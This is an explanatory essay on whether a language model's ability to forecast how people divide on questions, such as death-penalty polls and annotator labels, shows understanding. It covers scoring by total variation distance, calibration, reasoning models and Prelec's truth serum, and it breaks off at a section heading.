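# Can a model's ability to predict disagreement serve as a test of understanding?

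## What is being predicted, and what might it reveal?

Disagreement prediction means forecasting how a group will divide over a question. The group may be voters, experts, people paid to label data, or AI models. Here, the forecaster is a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"). Researchers give the model a question, ask how some population answers it, and compare the forecast with the population's actual answers.

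Many of these studies have practical aims. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) mention piloting surveys. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) want models to flag the items on which human labellers will disagree, so that a person can review them.

The forecasts might also show what a model understands. A contested question has no agreed answer for grading the model's own opinion, but a forecast of how people divide over it can be checked against how they actually divide. If the forecast is accurate, it is harder to tell whether the model understands the subject, the people, or the structure of their argument, or only remembers polls.

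### Three forecasts about one question

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,554 US adults whether they favoured or opposed the death penalty for people convicted of murder. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 66% favoured it and 32% opposed it. A table in Pew's *Majorities favor the death penalty and say it is morally justified* breaks the answers down by strength: 30% strongly favoured it, 36% somewhat favoured it, 20% somewhat opposed it, 13% strongly opposed it, and 2% gave no answer.

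One can forecast those shares. Together they make up the response distribution, meaning the share of a group that gives each possible answer.

Predicting who holds each view is a different task from predicting the overall split. The 66% support for the death penalty combines 84% among Republicans and Republican-leaning independents with 51% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. The same total could have come from two parties that each favoured it by two to one. Party is therefore a good guide to a Republican's view but almost no guide to a Democrat's. Education helps with Democrats, whose support falls from 60% among those with a high school education or less to 36% among those with a postgraduate degree. Oliphant and Cerda found that support hardly varies with education among Republicans. A forecaster that had learned only that educated people tend to oppose executions would therefore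 get the national pattern right but highly educated Republicans wrong.

One can also forecast what the dispute turns on. A crux is a sub-question on which two sides differ and whose answer could change the conclusion. Pew asked its respondents about four candidates, and Pew Research Center's *Supporters of the death penalty think it is morally justified* gives the share of each camp that accepts each claim:

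| Claim | All supporters | All opponents | Democratic supporters | Republican opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder | 90% | 26% | 86% | 38% |
| Black and White people are equally likely to receive it for similar crimes | 60% | 24% | 32% | 61% |
| It deters serious crime | 50% | 17% | 38% | 33% |
| Safeguards are adequate to keep innocent people from execution | 32% | 11% | 19% | 19% |

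Supporters and opponents of the death penalty differ most, by 64 points, on whether it is morally justified. They differ much less on deterrence, and a model that named deterrence as the crux would have to account for the half of all supporters who do not believe in it. The columns for Democratic supporters and Republican opponents are the most informative, because they show whether a belief follows a person's party or their position on the death penalty. Belief that sentencing is racially even-handed follows party, with Republican opponents holding it about twice as often as Democratic supporters, while belief that the death penalty is morally justified follows position.

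Even so, a wide gap between supporters and opponents on a belief does not make that belief a crux. Calling the death penalty morally justified is almost the same as saying one supports it, and a single survey cannot show which beliefs would change a person's position if they changed. *Hardening of the Attitudes* (Gross and Ellsworth, 1994) reviewed some twenty years of research and concluded that most people's views on capital punishment rest more on emotion than on information. Facts about deterrence and discrimination were generally irrelevant to those views, and people knew this. If that still holds, supporters mention deterrence, but their support does not depend on it. To check a predicted crux, a researcher would need to run an experiment that changes what people believe about deterrence and see whether any of them change sides, or at least interview the same people repeatedly.

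### What a good forecast could be evidence of

A forecaster might do well because it understands the subject, in this case capital punishment: what the law allows, how often courts convict the wrong person, and what studies of deterrence have found. It might instead understand the people, including what supporters and opponents believe, fear and take for granted. Or it might understand the structure of the dispute, including which beliefs each side needs to support its conclusion and which it could give up without changing that conclusion.

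Knowing a subject and being able to predict how opinion divides on it don't always go together. A criminologist may know the subject thoroughly and guess badly at Pew's figures on the death penalty, while a campaign pollster with no interest in criminology gets them nearly right. If Gross and Ellsworth are right that respondents make so little use of knowledge about the death penalty, that knowledge should help rather little in predicting how they split.

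Predicting disagreement is more closely linked to understanding when the disagreement arises from the thing being judged. In one of the datasets that Ni and colleagues use, several people labelled each social media post as hate speech or not. Some of the disagreement comes from the labellers' backgrounds, and some from posts that can reasonably be read in two ways. To predict that two in five labellers will call a post hateful, a model has to recognise the hateful reading, which requires understanding the post. Questions with a right answer are similar, because predicting which wrong answer people will choose takes some knowledge of the problem.

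To some extent, each forecast tests a different sort of understanding. The crux forecast, for example, tests a grasp of structure. A correct split is the weakest evidence, because a model can arrive at the same few numbers in many ways. Correctly predicting who takes which side requires at least some knowledge of the groups. But Pew has published the whole table above, so a model could recall any row of it.

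Understanding here means a grasp that carries over to cases the forecaster has not met, such as a reworded question, a new policy, or a group whose answers nobody has published. Mimicry means reproducing what a group says from stored associations, without such a grasp. Neither term implies anything about consciousness. A forecaster that only looked up answers in a long enough list of old polls would predict many splits correctly, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish understanding from mimicry. In *SIMBENCH*, a large benchmark of such forecasts, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking rising scores for "genuine understanding of complex human behavior".

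Testing a model on polls conducted after its training helps distinguish prediction from recall of published results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) includes a test on 250 questions from polls that nine pollsters in nine countries conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The developers had finished training all sixteen models in the study by then, so the training data could not have included the results. It could still have included earlier results for the same questions, because pollsters repeat their questions for decades.

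### Base models, post-trained models and three ways to ask

Developers first train a language model only to continue text, which produces a base model. Given the opening of a questionnaire, a base model continues it as similar documents tend to continue, and those documents contain answers from many sorts of people. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to please the people who rate its replies, or to solve problems whose solutions a program can check. The result is a post-trained model, such as the chat assistants that most people use. None of this further training is designed to preserve the spread of answers in the original text. Ni and colleagues point out that training on checkable problems in particular optimises a model for tasks with a single correct answer, whereas forecasting disagreement requires several answers in the right proportions.

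There are three common ways to get a distribution out of either kind of model.

The oldest method uses the model's token probabilities. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researcher gives the model a question with lettered answers and looks up the probability of each letter. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes exponentiating each letter's log probability and dividing the result by the sum for all the letters. Suppose a model gives 0.42 to A, 0.21 to B and 0.07 to C, and the remaining 0.30 to tokens that are not answers. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.70, gives 60%, 30% and 10%.

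In practice, first-token probabilities can be hard to use. A model may avoid the question by opening its reply with "As an AI model", in which case the most likely first token is "As", which isn't an answer. Companies also restrict access to the probabilities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) could obtain only the twenty most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used repeated sampling instead for GPT-5. For most of the models in that study, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close to 0 or 1. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) likewise notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion, with nearly all the probability on a few answers.

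An experiment with a biased coin suggests that a model's predictions can be inaccurate because of how researchers obtain them. Meister and colleagues told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the probability given in the prompt. When they asked the same model to write out thirty flips, or to state the probabilities, the results were much closer.

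In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts the answers instead of using the probabilities. Samples are often small. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five answers per question, or one answer to each of five paraphrases, and Ni and colleagues draw ten. With five draws, every share is a multiple of 20%, so the method cannot produce a forecast that a tenth of people hold a view. More draws cost more money. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which deals with travel destinations, estimates that capturing rare choices reliably takes thousands of calls per distribution.

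The result also depends on what the prompt asks for on each draw. If it asks for the model's own choice, the tally shows how consistently that one model makes the same choice. In the travel study, repeated requests for a single choice produced very few destinations, while one request for a full distribution produced 34 or 35. To forecast a population by sampling, the researcher has to have the model answer as a member of that population. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this emulation. The model answers as one participant after another, and the tally of its answers gives the distribution.

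The remaining approach, which the same paper calls estimation, is to ask the model directly what share of people would choose each answer. Asked how much people trust vaccines, with four answers from "a lot" to "not at all", a model might reply with 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, the source of this example, averages three such replies and rescales any that do not add up to 1.

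The choice of method affects what a good result is evidence of. A stated percentage can be a figure remembered from a headline, while a tally of sampled answers can't come from a headline as directly but may reflect only how often each view appears in the training text. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models and use stated percentages for instruction-tuned ones, because instruction-tuned models do consistently better when they state their forecast. This gives each kind of model its best chance, but any gap between the two kinds then mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the researchers asked.

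### From a forecast to a score

Once the forecast is a set of percentages, the usual measure of error is total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … )

Here P is the human distribution and Q the forecast. The distance is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It equals the smallest share of respondents who would have to change their answers to match the forecast.

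A raw distance is hard to judge, because some questions are easier than others. Hu and colleagues therefore compare the forecast with what a forecaster could achieve by knowing nothing and giving every answer an equal share. With U for that uniform distribution, the score is

100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect forecast scores 100, and the uniform forecast scores 0. Nothing stops a score from going below that.

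If people divide 60/30/10 among three answers to a question, the differences from a uniform split are 26.7, 3.3 and 23.3 percentage points. These add up to 53.3, and TVD(P, U) is half of that, or 0.267.

| Forecast | TVD from the human split | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 55/35/10 | 0.05 | 81 |
| Uniform, 33/33/33 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Everyone picks the first answer, 100/0/0 | 0.40 | −50 |

The last forecast names the majority answer correctly but scores worse than the uniform forecast, because it gives no probability to the answers 40% of people chose. With three possible answers, putting all the weight on the most common one beats the uniform forecast only if more than two-thirds of people choose it. Meister and colleagues found the same ordering on real data, where a forecast with all its weight on the most common answer was further from people's views than a uniform one. Because this score penalises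 overconfidence heavily, an unsure forecaster can limit the damage by staying near the uniform split, which is one of several ways to game the score.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a real poll question of this kind, on which 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. A forecast of 60/30/10 would score about 85 on this question.

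The score does not account for the order of the answers. On the death penalty question, a forecast that wrongly moved ten points from "strongly favor" to "somewhat favor" would lose as much as one that moved them to "strongly oppose", although only the second forecast gets the overall level of support wrong.

The score is also unstable when people divide almost evenly. Suppose the human split is 36/33/31 and the forecast is 31/38/31. The distance between them is 0.05, the same as for the forecast that scored 81 above, but the uniform forecast is only 0.027 from the human split, so the score is −88. At a perfectly even split, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues address both problems by dividing each question's error by the average value of TVD(P, U) across its dataset. This keeps the results stable but makes the score for any single question harder to interpret.

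A simpler measure covers only how well a model predicts the amount of disagreement. Ni and colleagues compute the correlation between the variance of the human labels and the variance the model predicts, which is useful for finding contested items. But if 80% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the model predicts 20%, the two variances are the same even though the model has the majority wrong, so the researchers also report a distance.

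### How exact are the human figures?

P comes from a sample, although the discussion so far has treated it as known, and a different sample would have given different shares. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 respondents and a share of 60%, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 5 percentage points. Roughly one such sample in twenty will give a share more than 10 points from the true one.

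Sampling error limits how well even a perfect forecast can score on average. If a population divides exactly 60/30/10 and a model predicts exactly those figures, samples of 100 people will still lie at an average distance of about 0.05 from the true split, so the forecast will score about 80 on average. With samples of 1,000, the same forecast will average about 94. When two models both score near 80 against a group of 100 people, the data may not show which is better.

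Large national polls have little sampling error. Pew reports a margin of error of plus or minus 1.9 points for its full sample of 3,554. But forecasting who takes which side requires estimates for smaller groups, where the error is larger. Oliphant and Cerda give no separate figure for Black Republicans because the survey reached too few of them. Hu and colleagues condition on one characteristic at a time, such as age or gender, because combining characteristics would leave groups too small for reliable estimates. Labelling data can have far fewer responses per item. If five people label a post and three of them call it hateful, the standard error on that 60% is about 22 points.

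Polls also carry uncertainty beyond the sampling error that a formula captures. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, reported in November that Gallup, another polling organisation, had found 49% of Americans in favour of the death penalty for convicted murderers, four months after Pew's 66%. Gallup polled 1,200 people after a failed execution in Tennessee, and 45% were opposed, according to Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*. The failed execution cannot explain much of the difference between the two polls, because Gallup's figure had fallen by only three points in a year.

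The survey method probably explains more. Between September 2019 and August 2020, Pew ran telephone and online surveys at nearly the same dates, and support was 9 to 13 points lower in the telephone surveys. Pew warns against comparing its online results directly with other organisations' telephone trends.

Differences between polls can greatly lower a model's score. Among people who took a side, Pew's split is about 67/33 and Gallup's about 52/48. A forecast that matched Pew's result exactly would miss Gallup's by 0.15, while a uniform 50/50 forecast would miss it by 0.02, so the first forecast would score several hundred points below zero. A fair test has to tell the model which organisation asked the question, when, and whether by telephone or online.

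## Is a well-calibrated model one that knows where people disagree?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true. Researchers have mostly measured it in language models on questions that have a right answer. It is a different skill from predicting disagreement, though the two can look alike because the model gives percentages in both cases. Calibration concerns how often the model is right, so a model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing how people divide on a question.

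The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

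| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. The model is overconfident where its confidence is highest and underconfident where its confidence is lowest.

The ECE depends partly on how the researcher draws the bins, as Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. A low ECE can also be nearly useless. The model above got 148 of 200 questions right, so if it had given 74% confidence for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone tell which answers to trust.

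### Three meanings of "60%"

When a model assigns 60% to an answer, the number can be the model's confidence that the answer is true, the share of people who would give that answer, or how often the model gives it when a researcher repeats the question.

Take the question of what the capital of Australia is, and suppose that in some group 70% of people say Sydney and 30% say Canberra, which is correct. A model that knows both the capital and the common mistake might produce these figures:

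| | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the answer is true | 1% | 99% |
| Forecast of the group's answers | 70% | 30% |
| The model's own answers when sampled | 0% | 100% |

Nothing is wrong with any of these rows. But reading the model's confidence as a forecast of the group's answers would give a total variation distance of 0.69, or about −245 on the scale where a uniform guess scores 0. If everyone in the group had said Sydney, the distance would have been 0.99.

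How often a model gives an answer can differ from both its confidence in that answer and how often people give it. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which Llama-2-13B-chat, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, put more than 60% of its probability on 5. No number is the true answer, so the 60% can't be confidence in a fact, and the request called for giving each number 10%. They argue that "calibration" has several distinct meanings, depending on whether a model's output should match a distribution named in the prompt, the facts, the range of valid answers, or the model's own competence.

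Researchers who write exams would like to use models to estimate how hard a question is for people, but they have run into the gap between true answers and popular ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) treated 21 models as a class of students. In one subject area, more than 90% of the models solved about a third of the questions that people found hardest. Telling a model to act as a weaker student did little to suppress its ability. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) raises the same problem for medical exams, where the results of a model that gets nearly everything right vary too little to separate hard questions from easy ones.

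Simulated pupils did better in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026). On school mathematics, their success rates correlated with those of real pupils at up to 0.82, and most of the models that were weaker at mathematics simulated pupils better than the stronger ones did. But the simulated pupils' most common wrong answer did not reliably match that of real pupils. To forecast people's answers about Australia's capital, a model has to know roughly how many will get it wrong and that those people will say Sydney.

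### Predicting one's own accuracy

Much of the work on models' confidence goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave base models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each lettered answer. The largest models were well calibrated, even on difficult logic questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Models trained further to please human raters looked badly calibrated, but flattening all their probabilities by the same factor largely fixed this.

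Next, the researchers showed each model an answer it had given and recorded the probability it assigned to that answer being true. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, especially when the model also saw several of its other attempts. Finally, they trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model gave very well calibrated estimates on new trivia questions but much less reliable ones on other tasks. Given one question it could answer and one it couldn't, it gave the first a higher estimate 86% of the time on trivia and 61% of the time on a story-completion task, compared with 50% by chance.

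Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a model trained this way might learn how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer. They compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. So the estimates reflect some self-knowledge, but perhaps also a good deal of general difficulty, which is closer to a prediction of how well everyone would do.

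In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what such training teaches by fine-tuning ten open models (training them further on one task) to predict their own accuracy on science, medicine and arithmetic questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the first figure uses confidence stated in words and the second uses a small added component that reads the model's internal state.

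Yax and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely their answers were to be right. On questions unlike those in training, the estimates tracked how heavily a model's answers concentrated on one option, right or wrong, more closely than they tracked accuracy. For one model on medical questions, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with this consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. A model that reliably picks the same wrong option therefore tends to get a high estimate on unfamiliar topics. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones may behave differently.

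### What happens to calibration without a right answer

Measuring a model's calibration requires correct answers to check its predictions against, but in many labelling tasks the "correct" answer is only the majority view of a few labellers. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) showed how unreliable that majority can be in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, using a dataset they built called ChaosNLI. It covers natural language inference, a standard task in which a labeller reads a context and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. A third of the items came from a variant of the task with two possible answers. For the rest, they chose items on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed.

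In one item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 labellers split evenly between "definitely correct" and "neither". In another, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five labellers had called that definitely correct, but 93 of the new 100 chose "neither". The extra labels changed the majority answer on 25% of the borderline items in one set and 32% in the other.

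The nine language models that the researchers tested were far from matching the human split. On a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, a second group of 100 people came within 0.07 of the first group, and no model got below 0.2. A model's accuracy did not predict how close it came to the human split. On both borderline sets, the least accurate model came closest on another measure of distance. The models dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had designed them to predict a range of opinion.

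In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used the same data to show where ECE fails. They considered an oracle that knows the exact human split on every item. If 60 of 100 people choose an answer, the oracle gives it 60%. The answer key is the majority label, so the oracle's top answer is always right, and its 60% confidence on this item counts as 40 points too low. On one of the two sets of borderline items, the oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, a model the researchers had trained for the task.

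Ni and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a model puts 100% on the majority answer to that item. The model has no calibration error, but it gives zero probability to the views of two-fifths of the people.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily bring a model's predictions much closer to the human split either. Flattening RoBERTa's probabilities cut its ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the predictions almost exactly matched that split on fewer items. Baan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance for each item.

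If calibration is measured against the label of one person picked at random instead of the majority label, the oracle is perfectly calibrated, but a much worse forecaster can be too. Suppose everyone says yes to half the items, and 20% of people say yes to each of the others. A model that answers 60% every time is calibrated, because a random person says yes 60% of the time. But its answer is 40 percentage points away from the true share on every item, and it can't tell the unanimous items from the divided ones.

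### Predicting individual labellers

If the majority label is a poor target, researchers can keep every person's label and ask systems to predict those. The Learning with Disagreements competitions began in 2021 and added this task in their third edition, in 2025. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on that edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. Its datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, and teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each person gave, or both. One paraphrase item pairs a question about having seen an alien craft with one about having seen an alien. The four labellers rated how similar the two were in meaning on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4.

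Fifteen teams took part, and the three best systems all predicted individuals' labels first and then combined the predictions into a distribution. The winning team put as many of a person's earlier labels into the prompt as it could. Those labels produced large gains, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Some smaller models benefited from demographics, particularly nationality and ethnicity. Individuals remained hard to predict in datasets with many labellers. On the irony data, which had 506 labellers, only the winning system did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, and it still got 29% of labels wrong, compared with 32% for guessing.

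Every labeller in the test data had also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the competition therefore did not test whether a system could predict how someone new would label the data. That ability would distinguish understanding from a good record of how particular people label.

Results have been weaker without training on labellers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) told four small open models to consider the perspectives of different groups when judging hateful, offensive and abusive messages. This improved their predictions of the majority label, but the models struggled to reproduce the spread of labels. Adding examples to the prompt often did not help.

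### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before answering could in principle work through how different people would see an item. Ni and colleagues tested this on five datasets. One has hate speech labels, another has people's preferences between chatbot replies, and the other three have labels for whether a Reddit comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The comments come from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 that keeps each labeller's answers, although most studies use only the combined label, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026).

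The researchers compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models told to reason step by step, and models trained on problems with checkable solutions, which reason at length by default. They tested each of these three at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt, and with two ways of getting a distribution (stated percentages and repeated sampling), for a total of 60 setups.

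They scored each setup on two measures. Variance correlation shows whether the model expects more disagreement on the items where people do disagree more. Distributional alignment is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people, and on a yes-or-no question it equals total variation distance. An example from the paper, with two items, shows how the measures can diverge:

| | Item 1: share saying yes | Item 2: share saying yes | Average gap |
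|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 40% | |
| Forecast A | 40% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Forecast B | 15% | 40% | 0.09 |

Forecast A is closer on average, but it ranks the wrong item as more contested. Forecast B would be better for choosing which item to send to a human reviewer because it gets the order right.

On random items, stated percentages beat sampling in 95% of comparisons on variance correlation and in 92.5% on distance. On the most divided items, they did better 98% of the time. Sampling was better at finding the majority label. The comparison does not settle whether sampling can predict disagreement, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority answer on every draw and show no disagreement.

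The models trained on checkable problems did worst where people were most divided. On those items they beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons. On random items they won 40% of comparisons on variance correlation and 62% on distance. Making these models reason for longer rarely helped.

Reasoning itself does not seem to be the cause, because step-by-step prompting brought the chat models closer to the human split in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on the most divided ones. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which a chat model and a model trained on checkable problems gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable problems focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. The sample is small, but the pattern fits a training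 method that rewards one correct answer.

Two much smaller models, fine-tuned on thousands of items with human labels, often beat all the large ones. On random hate speech items, the better small model reached a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large-model setup. The small models also did better on the emotion datasets.

Their results on chatbot preferences are odder. On the most divided items, one small model had an average gap of 0.09, half that of the best large model. Yet on random items the small models' variance correlations were 0.00 and 0.02, so their predictions were essentially unrelated to how contested the preferences were. This is probably because the researchers chose divided items where the minority was between a third and a half of the labellers, so every true share lies within 17 points of 50%. A forecaster that always answered 50% would have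 an average gap of at most 0.17. Averaged over the five sizes, the large models did worse than that on every dataset, with gaps between 0.19 and 0.29. The comparison is harsh because the models weren't told that the items had been picked for being divided, but it shows that a small gap on such items may come from hedging towards 50%.

### Are the two abilities unrelated?

Calibration and the ability to predict disagreement are distinct, but probably not entirely independent. Ni and colleagues call them "orthogonal abilities", citing other research in which lengthy reasoning improved models' calibration on their own answers. However, when Moore and colleagues tested 30 open models on general knowledge, reading comprehension and opinion questions, the models' uncertainty generally had a weak to moderate positive correlation with human uncertainty. Instruction tuning weakened this correlation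 and worsened the models' calibration.

An earlier paper from the group, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), found that some measures of a model's uncertainty matched people's uncertainty even when the model's preferred answers differed from theirs. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, every model became less certain as labellers disagreed more. But the larger models were more confident overall and further from the human labels.

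A likely reason for the overlap is that unclear or difficult items make both people and models uncertain. If so, a model's own uncertainty should help somewhat in finding items that divide people because they are hard to interpret. It should not help with a question like the capital of Australia, where the model is certain but people are not.

### Which disagreements could a forecaster foresee?

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two sources of disagreement among labellers. They may hold different beliefs about the correct label, or they may express the same belief inconsistently. Differences in belief can come from an ambiguous item, from people's values, or from information that some of them lack.

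Disagreement caused by ambiguity is the easiest to predict, because the cause is in the text. For example, someone gliding under a parachute may or may not be falling to safety. A forecaster that notices this can expect people to disagree, though an exact 50/50 split is harder to predict.

When people disagree because of their values, the forecaster also has to know who is answering. A post about immigrants may obviously divide people over whether it is hateful, but the proportions depend on the mix of labellers. Demographic groups are a rough guide to that mix. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that labellers working on the same items differ in how often they use each label, so some disagreement comes from personal habit. That would help explain why people's earlier labels were so useful in the 2025 competition.

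A forecaster who knows what the group knows and which mistake is tempting can predict disagreement caused by missing information. The item itself can also leave information out. For example, the description of the woman with headphones omits whether music is playing, so labellers have to decide how much to assume.

Carelessness is different because no one can predict who will click the wrong button on which item, but a forecaster can still learn the overall rate and allow for it. If 10% of labellers choose at random among three answers, an item on which everyone else agrees will show a split of about 93/3/3. Even good screening leaves some error. Nie and colleagues turned away about 40% of applicants for the three-answer task with a short entry test and blocked others later. The remaining workers' accuracy still levelled off at about 92% on items that almost everyone had agreed on.

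Labellers' explanations can show which of these causes produced a distribution of labels, which is not clear from the distribution alone. The natural language inference items in the 2025 competition come from VariErr, for which four labellers explained each label they gave and later judged whether each label and explanation pair was valid. Labels that fail this check are probably mistakes, so a forecaster that did not predict them has missed nothing about the item or the people.

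## Why might knowing what others will answer be a sign of expertise?

Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia often also knows that many people would say Sydney, while someone who believes it is Sydney has little reason to expect disagreement. If this pattern is general, a respondent's prediction of how others will answer the same question (a meta-prediction) is evidence of what the respondent knows. Economists and psychologists have used this idea to find the right answer when most people are wrong, and to identify experts who have no track record.

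### One's own answer as evidence about other people

People tend to think that their own choices are common. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) treated this as a bias. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes an experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". About half were willing, and they predicted that 61% of other students would be too. Those who refused predicted 30%, so at least one group had to be wrong.

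The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that both groups could be reasoning well. Each student knows one relevant fact, her own choice, which is a sample of one from the student body. Suppose she starts with no idea how many would wear the sign and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives an expected share of two-thirds if she would wear it and one-third if she wouldn't. That gap of 33 points is close to the 31 points between the two groups of students. Dawes (1999) later put the argument in terms of correlation. A common behaviour is more likely to turn up in any one person, and because correlation is symmetric, a behaviour that turns up in one person, including oneself, is more likely to be common.

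However, people rely too much on their own answers when estimating how others will answer. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 personality statements and what share of adults would agree. If the students had relied on their own answers only as far as the statistics justify, agreeing with a statement should not have correlated with overestimating its popularity. The average correlation was 0.16. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true figure after every estimate reduced it.

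A person's prediction of others' answers starts partly from her own view, and some of that influence is rational. McCoy and Prelec represent this with a private signal, a piece of evidence that one person has and others may lack. The signal determines both how she answers and how she expects others to answer, so her prediction can reveal something about her evidence.

### Prelec's truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT built a payment rule on similar reasoning in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k then receives this score:

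score = log(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x_j log(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who chose answer j, y_j is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the average prediction for answer k across all respondents. The first part, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α sets how much the prediction counts.

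In a made-up example, respondents are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes while 35% say no. Each person who says yes predicts that 82% of respondents will say yes, and each person who says no predicts that 62% will, so the average prediction is 75%.

| | Respondents who say yes | Respondents who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 65% | 35% |
| Predicted share saying yes | 82% | 62% |
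| Information score | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| Prediction score (with α = 1) | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Prelec's formula uses geometric averages, which come to about 74% for yes and 23% for no. The respondents who say no do better on both parts, and they are right, because the capital is Harrisburg.

The scheme rewards honesty for the reason Dawes gave. A respondent who believes the answer is yes treats her own belief as evidence that yes is common. Many others lack that evidence, so she should expect them to underestimate how common yes is. Yes is therefore the answer she thinks most likely to be more common than people predicted on average, and she expects a lower score from any other answer. This holds if everyone else is also honest and the group is large.

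The formula does not use a correct answer, so a researcher can apply it to questions about taste or private conduct. For the same reason, a high score alone is not evidence that an answer is true.

### The surprisingly popular answer

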